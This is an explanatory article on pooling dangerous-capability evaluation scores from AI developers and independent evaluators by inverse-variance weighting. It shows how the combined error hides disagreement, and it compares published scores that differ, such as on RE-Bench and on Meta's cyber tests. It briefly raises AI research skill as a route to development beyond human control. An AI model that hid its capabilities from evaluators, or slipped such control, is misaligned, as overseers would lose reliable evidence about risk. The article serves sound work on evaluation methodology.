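# Inverse-variance pooling of dangerous-capability evaluations across AI labs, and why its combined error ignores disagreement

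## What is being pooled, and how does inverse-variance averaging work?

Inverse-variance pooling averages several estimates of one quantity, giving more weight to precise estimates than to noisy ones. Mathematicians worked out the idea two centuries ago for astronomy and surveying, and medical researchers now routinely use it to combine clinical trials. The estimates here come from tests of AI models, which measure things like how often a model breaks into a simulated corporate network or how much it helps a beginner write a laboratory protocol. Several organisations test the same models and publish different numbers. Inverse-variance pooling would combine those numbers into one, though using it for AI tests is still a proposal.

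### The tests and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) made an early case for such tests. A general-purpose model can acquire skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design that its developers never sought, so someone has to test for them.

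CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment may help a state with centrifuges a good deal, but it does little for someone who has none. A test score is therefore at best one part of a judgement about danger.

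Here, an evaluator is any organisation that tests an AI model, whether its developer, a government institute or an independent tester. The British government set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable models of their day). Its staff use question sets that software can grade, long written tasks, simulated networks for the model to attack, and experiments with human volunteers. METR, an independent nonprofit, measures how well models work on their own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI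 Evaluations Matter?* counts 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

OpenAI says it has outsiders test its models to help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Outside tests are also useful because a developer has an interest in the results of its own. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outsiders often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. UK AISI has described an independent evaluation as a snapshot, and considered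 the science too young for such evaluations to certify a system as safe. Anyone who wants to know what a given model can do may therefore have several snapshots that examine it in different ways.

### What the evaluators report

The simplest result is a pass rate, the share of attempts in which the model succeeds. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

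A pass rate describes a model in a particular set-up. A model needs a scaffold to act, which is the software around it that gives it tools, prompts and memory. Evaluators also do elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance by adjusting prompts, scaffold, budget and number of attempts. UK AISI spent two weeks on elicitation for one cyber agent, improving its tools, instructions and structure, and raised its performance by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) that an unoptimised one used.

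Other evaluations measure how much better people do with a model than without it, expressed as an uplift ratio. UK AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) across a range of computer-based biology tests.

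Both figures are odds ratios. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the biology study, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which made them about three and a half times as accurate, but their odds rose more than fourfold. Two evaluators with identical results could therefore report different numbers if one divides odds and the other divides accuracies. Uplift on on-screen tasks also doesn't guarantee uplift in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory and, as CSIS notes, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

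Evaluators of autonomous work often report a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is that wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, so few were left to show the limit of its ability. Eight months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are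 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were getting harder to measure.

### From a pass rate to a standard error

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, starts from the observation that an evaluation is an experiment and its score is a noisy estimate of some underlying quantity. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already set out the statistics for estimating the size of that noise.

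If a hypothetical model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, its pass rate is 0.50, but another hundred attempts might have produced 46 successes, or 55. To measure this variation, an evaluator scores each attempt 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For a single attempt with true success chance p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.50. Averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n, so a hundred attempts give 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.05. It is the expected size of the chance error in one evaluator's estimate, as that evaluator calculates it.

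A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 0.40 to 0.60. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true pass rate.

For the network attack, the same arithmetic gives a standard error of about 0.155 for 6 successes in 10, and an interval from roughly 0.30 to 0.90. For 3 in 10, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58. The formula is crude with so few attempts, but it shows how little ten attempts can establish about the gap between two models. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

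If an evaluator publishes only a 95% interval, a reader can usually recover the standard error by dividing the interval's width by 3.92, which is twice 1.96. For ratios and time horizons, the reader should first take logarithms, because these intervals extend further above the estimate than below it and logarithms make them roughly symmetric. The biology study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes 0.97 to 1.93 in natural logarithms, a width of 0.96, which gives a standard error of about 0.245 for the logged odds ratio.

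### Where the weights come from

Suppose two evaluators have estimated the same quantity. Call their estimates y₁ and y₂ and their standard errors s₁ and s₂. Any weighted average of the two has the form

a·y₁ + (1 − a)·y₂

where the weights add up to one, so that if both estimates are right on average, the combination is too. If the two chance errors are independent, the variance of this average is

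V = a²s₁² + (1 − a)²s₂²

The best a is the one that makes V smallest. Setting the derivative of V with respect to a equal to zero gives 2a·s₁² − 2(1 − a)·s₂² = 0, and solving for a gives

a = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²)

Dividing top and bottom by s₁²s₂² turns this into

a = (1/s₁²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Each estimate's weight is therefore proportional to one over its squared standard error, or variance, which gives the method its name. The second derivative of V with respect to a, 2(s₁² + s₂²), is positive, so these weights minimize the variance V. The minimum is 1/(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

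The result holds for any number of estimates. Give each one the weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ². Then:

- pooled value = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ
- combined standard error = 1/√Σwᵢ

The inverse-variance average has the smallest variance of any weighted average whose weights add up to one. When all the standard errors are equal, the pooled value is the ordinary average.

For a worked example, again invented, let evaluator A find 50 successes in 100 attempts and evaluator B 15 successes in 25. A's pass rate is 0.50 with standard error 0.05. B's is 0.60 with standard error 0.098, or near enough 0.10. The weights are 1/0.05² = 400 for A and 1/0.10² = 100 for B, so the pooled value is

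(400 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.60) / 500 = 0.52

and the combined standard error is 1/√500, about 0.045. The 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.61. A plain average would have given 0.55 with a standard error of 0.056, which is worse than ignoring B altogether. With the right weights, B's small test still helps a little.

We can check the answer by combining all the attempts, which gives 65 successes in 125, or 0.52, with a standard error of 0.045. Pooling treats the two evaluators as one evaluator who made more attempts. Whether that fairly describes two separate organisations depends on whether the mathematical assumptions hold.

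### What has to be true

The derivation assumes that the errors are independent. If A and B tend to err in the same direction, V gains a positive term that the formula omits, so the formula gives too small a standard error. For example, if two evaluators with standard errors of 0.05 share exactly the same error, the formula gives 0.035, but the true standard error is still 0.05. Shared tools could cause this kind of correlation. METR says it moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework that UK AISI developed, so a fault in Inspect could now push both organisations' results in the same direction.

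Inverse-variance averaging also needs the variances to be known, but evaluators have to estimate them and can easily estimate too low. For example, they may treat ten attempts at each of ten tasks as a hundred independent attempts. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Repeating those tasks adds almost no information about how the model would do on different ones. *evalci* cites Miller's work as showing that standard errors that allow for such repetition can be more than three times the naive ones. An evaluator whose standard error is three times too small gets nine times the weight it should. Smaller omissions also distort the weights. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take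 people, and the intervals widened by 14%. A standard error too small by that factor inflates a weight by about 30%.

Evaluations can also be biased, meaning they contain error that does not average out. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. More attempts would not have exposed the mistake, and a standard error that measures only chance variation does not account for such mistakes. UK AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. If every evaluator fails to elicit models' full capabilities, the pooled estimate will be too low, and its narrow interval will make it look reliable.

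The most demanding condition is the common-value assumption, which says that all evaluators measure the same true number and differ only by chance. This is often reasonable in astronomy, because a star has one position, but a model's pass rate depends on the tasks, the scaffold and the token budget. UK AISI limits its standard cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each to compare models over time, and allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. If two evaluators gave the same model the same task under those two limits, they would be measuring different quantities, and their average would not estimate either one.

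Under these conditions, the weights minimise the variance whatever shape the errors' distributions have, as long as the variances are finite. But the 95% interval is valid only if the combined error is roughly normal, which is doubtful for a handful of ten-attempt tests.

### Origins and appeal

The mathematics comes from the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 and Carl Friedrich Gauss justified using probability soon afterwards. They wanted to reconcile observations of unequal quality. In the 1930s the statistician William Cochran worked on a problem closer to the present one, how to combine a series of similar experiments, such as field trials of one crop treatment at several sites. He returned to it in a 1954 paper on combining estimates from different experiments. In medicine, Karl Pearson collated several studies of typhoid inoculation in 1904, but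 the practice spread only after Gene Glass named it "meta-analysis" in 1976. By one count, published meta-analyses rose from 334 in 1991 to 9,135 in 2014.

Inverse-variance averaging is appealing for AI evaluations because the tests are small, and making them larger takes a lot of time and resources. A single time-horizon measurement takes METR about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. UK AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more in its standard cyber set, and few human timings for them. Trials with volunteers need laboratories and take months. No single evaluator can easily narrow its own interval, and pooling looks like a way to get a narrower one from work that others have already done.

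Inverse-variance pooling requires only one estimate and one standard error from each evaluator. Evaluators don't have to share the tasks themselves, which matters because UK AISI, for one, withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Each added test lowers the combined standard error, however noisy the test is. For a given standard error, the test's result doesn't affect the size of the reduction.

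## Why does the combined error stay the same when evaluators disagree?

The combined standard error, 1/√Σwᵢ, depends only on the weights, and each weight depends only on one evaluator's standard error. The results, yᵢ, are not in the formula. Two evaluators who find pass rates of 0.20 and 0.80 therefore get the same combined error as two who both find 0.50, if both pairs have the same standard errors.

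### The algebra

Suppose evaluator i could run its test forever, with the same tasks and the same scaffold. Call the pass rate it would end up with θᵢ, the evaluator's true value. The result it actually publishes is

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is a chance error with variance sᵢ². Substituting this into the formula for the pooled value splits it into two parts:

Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ = Σwᵢθᵢ / Σwᵢ + Σwᵢeᵢ / Σwᵢ

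The part containing the θᵢ is a fixed number. It would be the same if the evaluators repeated their tests, however far apart the θᵢ are. All the variation comes from the part containing the eᵢ. If the chance errors are independent, its variance is

Σwᵢ²sᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

Since wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², each wᵢ²sᵢ² is just wᵢ. The fraction reduces to 1/Σwᵢ, and its square root is the combined standard error.

This derivation doesn't require the θᵢ to be equal. The formula estimates how much the average would typically move if the same evaluators ran the same tests again. Two evaluators could disagree widely and each get nearly the same result on a second run, so their average would hardly move.

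Particle physicists average measurements in the same way. Cowan (2018) writes in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* that the standard deviation of such an estimate is "a property of the model and not of a particular data set" and therefore cannot express how well the data fit the model.

### Three evaluators who agree, and three who don't

Suppose three evaluators test the same model, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their results could be close together (0.44, 0.45 and 0.46) or scattered (0.30, 0.45 and 0.60).

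Each weight is 1/0.03², or about 1,111, and the three add up to about 3,333. Because the weights are equal, the pooled value is the ordinary average, which is 0.45 for both sets. Both sets also have a combined standard error of 1/√3,333, or about 0.017, and a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.48. In the scattered set, two of the three evaluators reported results far outside that interval.

In practice, an evaluator calculates the standard error of a pass rate p over n attempts as √(p(1 − p)/n), so the results do affect the weights slightly. But this doesn't make the combined error account for disagreement. If each evaluator makes 250 attempts, the close results give a combined error of 0.0182, and the scattered results give a slightly smaller one, 0.0176, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p moves away from 0.5.

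This effect becomes serious when pass rates are low. Suppose one evaluator sees 1 success in 100 attempts and another sees 50 in 100. The first evaluator's standard error is about a fifth of the second's, so its result gets about 25 times the weight. The pooled pass rate is 2.9%, with an interval from 1.0% to 4.8%, even though half of the second evaluator's attempts succeeded.

Something similar happens with real data. In a talk that reuses the title *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice, Lumley and Higgins (2025) used 18 studies of pain after kidney biopsies, in which between 0.3% and 21% of patients reported pain. Pooling the raw proportions by inverse variance gives 0.8%, with an interval from 0.6% to 1.1%. One study, with 3 cases among 1,055 patients, gets about two thirds of the weight. Dividing the total number of patients in pain by the total number of patients gives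 about 4%. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, advises against inverse-variance methods when events are rare.

### Measuring the disagreement with Q and I²

The evaluators' published numbers do contain the information about disagreement. The usual measure is Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared gaps between each estimate and the pooled value, in units of the estimate's standard error:

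Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − pooled value)²

For the scattered results, the estimates of 0.30 and 0.60 are each 0.15, or five standard errors, from the pooled value. Each adds 5², or 25, to Q, and the estimate of 0.45 adds nothing, so Q is 50. For the close results, Q is only 0.22.

If all k evaluators have the same true value, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and a mean of k − 1. With three evaluators, there are 2 degrees of freedom, so the chance that Q exceeds x is e^(−x/2). Q would exceed 50 by luck about once in 70 billion trials.

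I² turns Q into a share of the variation that chance does not explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

The scattered results give 48/50, or 96%. For the close results the formula gives a negative number, which by convention counts as zero.

A large I² doesn't necessarily mean large gaps between results, because I² also depends on the standard errors. For the same scattered results, standard errors of 0.015 would give a Q of 200 and an I² of 99%, while standard errors of 0.15 would give a Q of 2 and an I² of zero. In a 2025 keynote titled *Misunderstandings and misuses of commonly-cited methods for meta-analyses*, Julian Higgins, who helped introduce I², included it among the methods that researchers routinely misunderstand or misuse.

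Anyone who has the numbers needed for pooling can also calculate Q, but they have to do so separately. *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis* (Rice, Higgins and Lumley, 2018) shows that for large, valid studies Q is statistically independent of the pooled value divided by its standard error. A reader who sees only the pooled result and its interval can't infer how much the evaluators disagreed.

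The main example is a genetic study that combined results from six groups of people to estimate one gene variant's effect on blood pressure. The measures of disagreement between the groups were Q = 10.02, on 5 degrees of freedom, and I² = 50%. Inverse-variance pooling, which ignores this disagreement, gave a standard error of about 0.09 millimetres of mercury. A method that allows for it gave about 0.14, an increase one might expect from halving the data. The original researchers published the result with the smaller standard error, as is standard in their field.

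### How wrong the error can be

How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the reader wants to know μ, the average result across a large population of evaluators similar to these three. The evaluators' true values vary around μ with variance τ², called the between-evaluator variance. This variation is in addition to the chance error within each evaluation.

The three scattered results have a sample variance of 0.0225. Chance error accounts for 0.03², or 0.0009, of this. The remaining 0.0216 is an estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.147. A typical evaluator's true pass rate would therefore be about 15 percentage points above or below μ.

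Each result now varies around μ with variance τ² + s² = 0.0225. Averaging three of them gives a variance of 0.0225/3 = 0.0075, so the actual standard error is 0.087, five times the 0.017 that the formula gives.

The nominal 95% interval extends 0.034 on either side of the average, which is 0.39 times the actual standard error of 0.087. If the average is normally distributed around μ, the interval would contain μ only about 30% of the time.

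The calculation uses 0.0216 as the exact value of τ², but three results can give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for τ² based on these results starts at about 0.005. Even if τ² were that low, the nominal interval would contain μ only about 55% of the time.

More attempts barely help. Halving each evaluator's standard error here means going from about 275 attempts to about 1,100. The nominal error halves, but the actual error stays almost where it was:

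| Attempts per evaluator | Standard error of each | Nominal combined error | Actual combined error | How often the "95%" interval contains μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 275 | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 30% |
| about 1,100 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 16% |
| about 4,400 | 0.0075 | 0.004 | 0.085 | 8% |

With unlimited attempts, the nominal error would fall to zero, but the actual error would fall only to τ/√3, or 0.085. Only more evaluators can reduce it further. With standard errors of 0.03, it would take 75 evaluators to achieve the precision that the formula gives for three.

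Simulations show the same problem when studies differ in size. Stevens (2026), in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed effects approaches*, simulated 160,000 meta-analyses for each of several combinations of between-study variance (τ²) and number of studies. The studies' true effects varied around a mean of zero, and Stevens counted how often the inverse-variance interval contained zero. It did so 95% of the time when there was no variation between studies. At the highest τ² tested, 0.15, it did so 61% of the time with five studies and 53% with 35 studies, which made the intervals narrower.

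τ² doesn't reveal why the evaluators differ. Two organisations might have given the model different tools, so that its pass rate really does differ between their tests. Or one of them might have a faulty grader. *On computation of a common mean* (2011) models each measurement as the true value plus a random error plus a systematic error, and the scatter of the systematic errors then plays the same part as τ². The arithmetic is the same for both explanations, and the published pass rates alone can't separate them.

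### When the formula is right

Under the common-value assumption, all the θᵢ are equal, τ² is zero, and the nominal error is the actual error. Any gap between the results is due to chance, so a wide gap is no reason to distrust the average more than a narrow one. The assumption could fit two evaluators who run the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget. Rice and colleagues say it is justified only when studies are near replicates. A Q of 50 makes it almost impossible to believe for the scattered results.

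Their defence of the formula doesn't depend on that assumption, however. They distinguish a "fixed-effect" model, in which there is one true effect, from a "fixed-effects" model, in which each study has its own. The true effects in the plural version can be as different as they like. The pooled value then estimates

Σwᵢθᵢ / Σwᵢ

which is a weighted average of these particular studies' true values. It is also the fixed part of the pooled value in the algebra above. Since only the chance errors make the pooled value vary around this average, 1/√Σwᵢ is the right standard error for it. For the scattered results, an interval from 0.42 to 0.48 would contain the average of the three evaluators' own true pass rates 95% of the time, with no assumption that they agree.

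*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, guidance that medical researchers use when reporting systematic reviews, includes this reading as one of two interpretations of the model. *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta-analysis* compares the two. Both give the same pooled value and standard error but differ in the quantity being estimated.

Rice and colleagues give a reason to care about this average. Researchers with everyone's raw data would commonly fit one regression to all of it, adjusting for which study each person came from. In large samples, the fixed-effects average estimates the same quantity as that regression, whether or not the studies' effects are equal. Someone who would accept the regression as a summary should therefore accept the average too.

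The narrow error is also the right one for testing whether there is any effect. Suppose several evaluators measure how much a model helps novices plan a biology experiment. If the model doesn't help in any of their tests, all the true effects are zero, so they are equal and τ² is zero. A pooled effect several standard errors above zero is therefore good evidence that the model helps in at least one of the tests. But it doesn't show that the model helps in all of them, or how much it would help in a new one.

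For the scattered results, the main questions and their answers are:

| Question | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| What is the one pass rate that all three evaluators measured? | 0.42 to 0.48, if there is one |
| What is the average of these three evaluators' own true pass rates? | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| What is the average across a wider population of similar evaluators? | 0.28 to 0.62, taking τ² as known |

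The last interval is too narrow in practice because nobody knows τ² exactly. Several methods estimate τ² and widen the interval accordingly.

### The dispute over the fixed-effects average

Stevens accepts that the fixed-effects interval covers its own target, but he objects that this target depends on the data. The weights come from the studies' variances, so researchers don't know which average they are estimating until the results are in.

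With the three invented evaluators, the pooled value depends on who makes more attempts. Suppose the one who found 0.30 makes four times as many attempts and finds 0.30 again. Its standard error falls to 0.015, and its share of the weight rises from a third to two thirds. The pooled value drops from 0.45 to 0.375, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.40. If the evaluator who found 0.60 had made the extra attempts instead, the pooled value would have risen to 0.525, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.55. The two intervals don't overlap, although the model and all three pass rates are the same in both cases. On the fixed-effects reading, both intervals are correct because they describe different weighted averages of the pass rates.

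Stevens describes two trials of a drug for fatigue in cancer patients. One recruited patients on chemotherapy and the other recruited patients who were not. When he pooled the results, the trials' weights were 43% and 57% for fatigue scores, but 16% and 84% for side effects. The estimates of benefit and harm therefore describe different mixtures of patients. Similarly, a pooled cyber score and a pooled biology score could describe different mixtures of the same evaluators.

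He also points out that a meta-analysis involves two levels of sampling. Running the same studies again would have produced different data, and another search might have found different studies. The fixed-effects interval allows only for different data from the same studies. For AI evaluations, it similarly omits the possibility that a different set of organisations could have tested the model.

The statistician Keith O'Rourke made a related criticism much earlier. In a 2017 blog post, *What am I missing and what will this paper likely lead researchers*, he asked which population the average is supposed to describe. The number of patients in a trial depends on its funding and how well its staff recruit, so we have little reason to expect the combined patients to resemble any population a doctor cares about. The objection seems at least as strong for AI tests, where the number of attempts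 can depend on an evaluator's computing budget. O'Rourke also worried that researchers would choose this method because narrow intervals are easier to publish, and he complained that the paper gave little advice on when to use them.

Rice replied in the comments that he and his co-authors meant to explain what different methods provide, not to tell people which to use. They do concede part of the point in their paper, which discusses trials of magnesium for heart attacks. Several small trials suggested a benefit, and two large ones, one with 58,050 patients, found none. Whether the fixed-effects average is useful there depends on whether the combined patients represent the population of interest.

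Giving every study equal weight stops the target from moving. *Fixed-effects model* (2020) describes this unweighted average as an alternative to the weighted one. In the example above, the unweighted average would stay at 0.45 whichever evaluator made the extra attempts. That seems an improvement for a handful of evaluators, since the answer shouldn't depend on who had the most computing time. But the standard error of the unweighted average still comes only from the sᵢ, so it too stays the same when the evaluators disagree.

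Rice and colleagues say that the fixed-effects model gives no basis for predicting what a new study would find. In the 2025 talk they also recommend reporting the spread of the true values next to the average. For the kidney biopsies, the weighted standard deviation of the studies' pain rates was about 6 percentage points, more than the overall rate of 4%. Someone who saw only the overall rate and its narrow interval would have a poor idea of how common pain is at any particular hospital.

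The fixed-effects defence is therefore mathematically sound, but it applies only to summarising what these evaluators would find with these set-ups. A reader who wants to know what the model would do in someone else's tests can't use the interval from 0.42 to 0.48.

### Why a Q test can miss disagreement

Rice and colleagues argue that the choice of interval should depend on the question being asked, so they reject the procedure of testing for disagreement first and using the narrow interval if Q is not significant. The procedure is also unreliable with few evaluators, because the Q test then often misses substantial disagreement.

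If each evaluator had made only 20 attempts, the earlier pass rates of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 would correspond to 6, 9 and 12 successes. The standard errors would be about 0.11, and Q would be about 4. If the evaluators had the same true value, a Q at least that large would occur about one time in seven. The test would therefore not reject agreement at the usual 5% level, even though one evaluator saw twice as many successes as another.

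For three equally precise evaluators, it is easy to calculate how often the test succeeds. Between-evaluator variance makes Q larger by a factor of (s² + τ²)/s² on average. If the true values are normally distributed, the chance that a test at significance level α detects the disagreement is

α^(s²/(s² + τ²))

Suppose the standard errors are 0.03 and τ is 0.05, so that evaluators' true pass rates typically differ from their mean by about five percentage points. Disagreement of this size reduces the coverage of the nominal 95% interval to about 69%, but the test at the 5% level misses it about 55% of the time.

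Medical statisticians know this weakness well. *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* warns that Q usually has low power, so it often fails to detect differences that exist. Cochrane's training material gives the same warning when studies are small or few, and uses a 10% significance level instead of 5%. In the example with a τ of 0.05, the 10% level raises the detection rate only to about 54%. In the blood pressure study, Q had a p-value of 0.074, so the test finds disagreement at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

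With many studies, the Q test has the opposite problem and can detect differences too small to matter. This is far from happening with AI evaluations. If two evaluators each made ten attempts at a simulated network attack, as UK AISI did with each model, and got standard errors of about 0.155, their pass rates would have to differ by more than 43 percentage points for the test to detect disagreement at the 5% level.

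## How much do evaluators of the same model disagree?

The scattered evaluators in the last section, whose pass rates were 15 percentage points apart, were hypothetical. Some real evaluators have differed by more than that, and others by only a point or two. It is hard to tell which is typical because organisations rarely publish results for the same model on the same test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles 101,955 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (52%). Among all the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, so the measured rate of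 disagreement depends heavily on which results count as comparable.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. If it means five percentage points, the results of two evaluators with standard errors of 0.03 would differ by more than that about 24% of the time even if their true pass rates were equal. Finding out how much of a gap is real requires looking at particular comparisons and at how each evaluator ran its test.

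### Close agreement on science questions

The best-documented agreement is on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It tests general scientific knowledge and isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself, compared its own scores with those that developers had published for eight models:

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
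|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral endorsed. Epoch tested each gap separately and found none statistically significant. It concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically, at least on this benchmark.

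We can also combine the eight gaps as Q does, by adding their squares, which gives about 3.0. If the published scores varied around Epoch AI's with the standard errors in the table, the sum would average 8 and would be 3.0 or lower only about 7% of the time. Including the chance error in the published scores would raise the expected sum further. The two sides therefore agree more closely than we would expect from their standard errors, probably because they used the same questions, so chance differences in which questions were included affected both alike.

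The typical (root-mean-square) gap in the table is 1.7 points. Two results that far apart have a sample standard deviation of 1.2 points, far less than the 15 points in the invented example.

In another case, results on the same benchmark disagreed. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran that version 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points, so the gap was more than three standard errors. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Reuel and colleagues compared developers' and outsiders' reports for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, looking for the basic details that someone would need to rerun the test. The outsiders' reports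 contained 16.6% of these details on average, and the developers' reports contained none.

### Large gaps in 2024 and 2025

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, also doesn't test a dangerous capability. OpenAI announced a score of 25% for its o3 model before releasing it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) discusses the clearest disagreement, which was over a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI tested it with its own scaffold and got 11%.

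Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more computation per problem, or tested on different problems. The institute's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, later added that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. A commenter on the essay concluded that most of the gap probably came from OpenAI testing its best internal version while Epoch AI tested the public one. If so, the two organisations were measuring different things. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* also describes a disagreement about the benchmark's harder tiers. OpenAI's score on the hardest tier was almost as high as its overall score, but Epoch AI found that a version of o3-mini with less reasoning time did much worse on the harder tiers than on the easiest.

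Another difference between the two organisations is that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The mathematicians who contributed problems reportedly learned of this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. Such access could raise a developer's score, but none of the explanations above depends on it.

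Two results of 32% and 11% have a sample standard deviation of about 15 points, the same as in the invented example. The invented spread was therefore not exaggerated, at least for a hard benchmark on which evaluators choose their own set-ups.

Dangerous-capability evaluations from the same period show gaps of similar size or larger. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compares results on a subset of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. Developers treat skill at AI research as potentially dangerous because it could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. Anthropic scored the model informally known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21, while METR had earlier scored it at 0.51 on the same subset. Anthropic scored its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.24. The gap between the two evaluators was ten times the gap between the two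 models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes Anthropic's elicitation was weaker and says the company should have explained the difference.

The gap was even larger for Meta, which had used tests of cyber skills to argue that one of its models was not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests could not have established that.

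In these cases, the developers' scores were higher than the outsiders' on science and mathematics, and lower on AI research and cyber skills. Both gaps occurred with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic reported a higher score than Epoch AI on GPQA Diamond and a lower one than METR on RE-Bench. Developers have commercial reasons to work hard for a high mathematics score, but much less reason to do so on a test where a high score would oblige them to add safeguards.

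This sample is small and selective. Stein-Perlman calls his own examples cherry-picked, because developers publish too little about their elicitation for a systematic comparison. But if the pattern holds more widely, developers' results on dangerous capabilities would tend to be too low, rather than scattered evenly around the true value. Averaging a developer's result with an outsider's would then carry part of that error into the pooled value.

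### Comparisons from 2026

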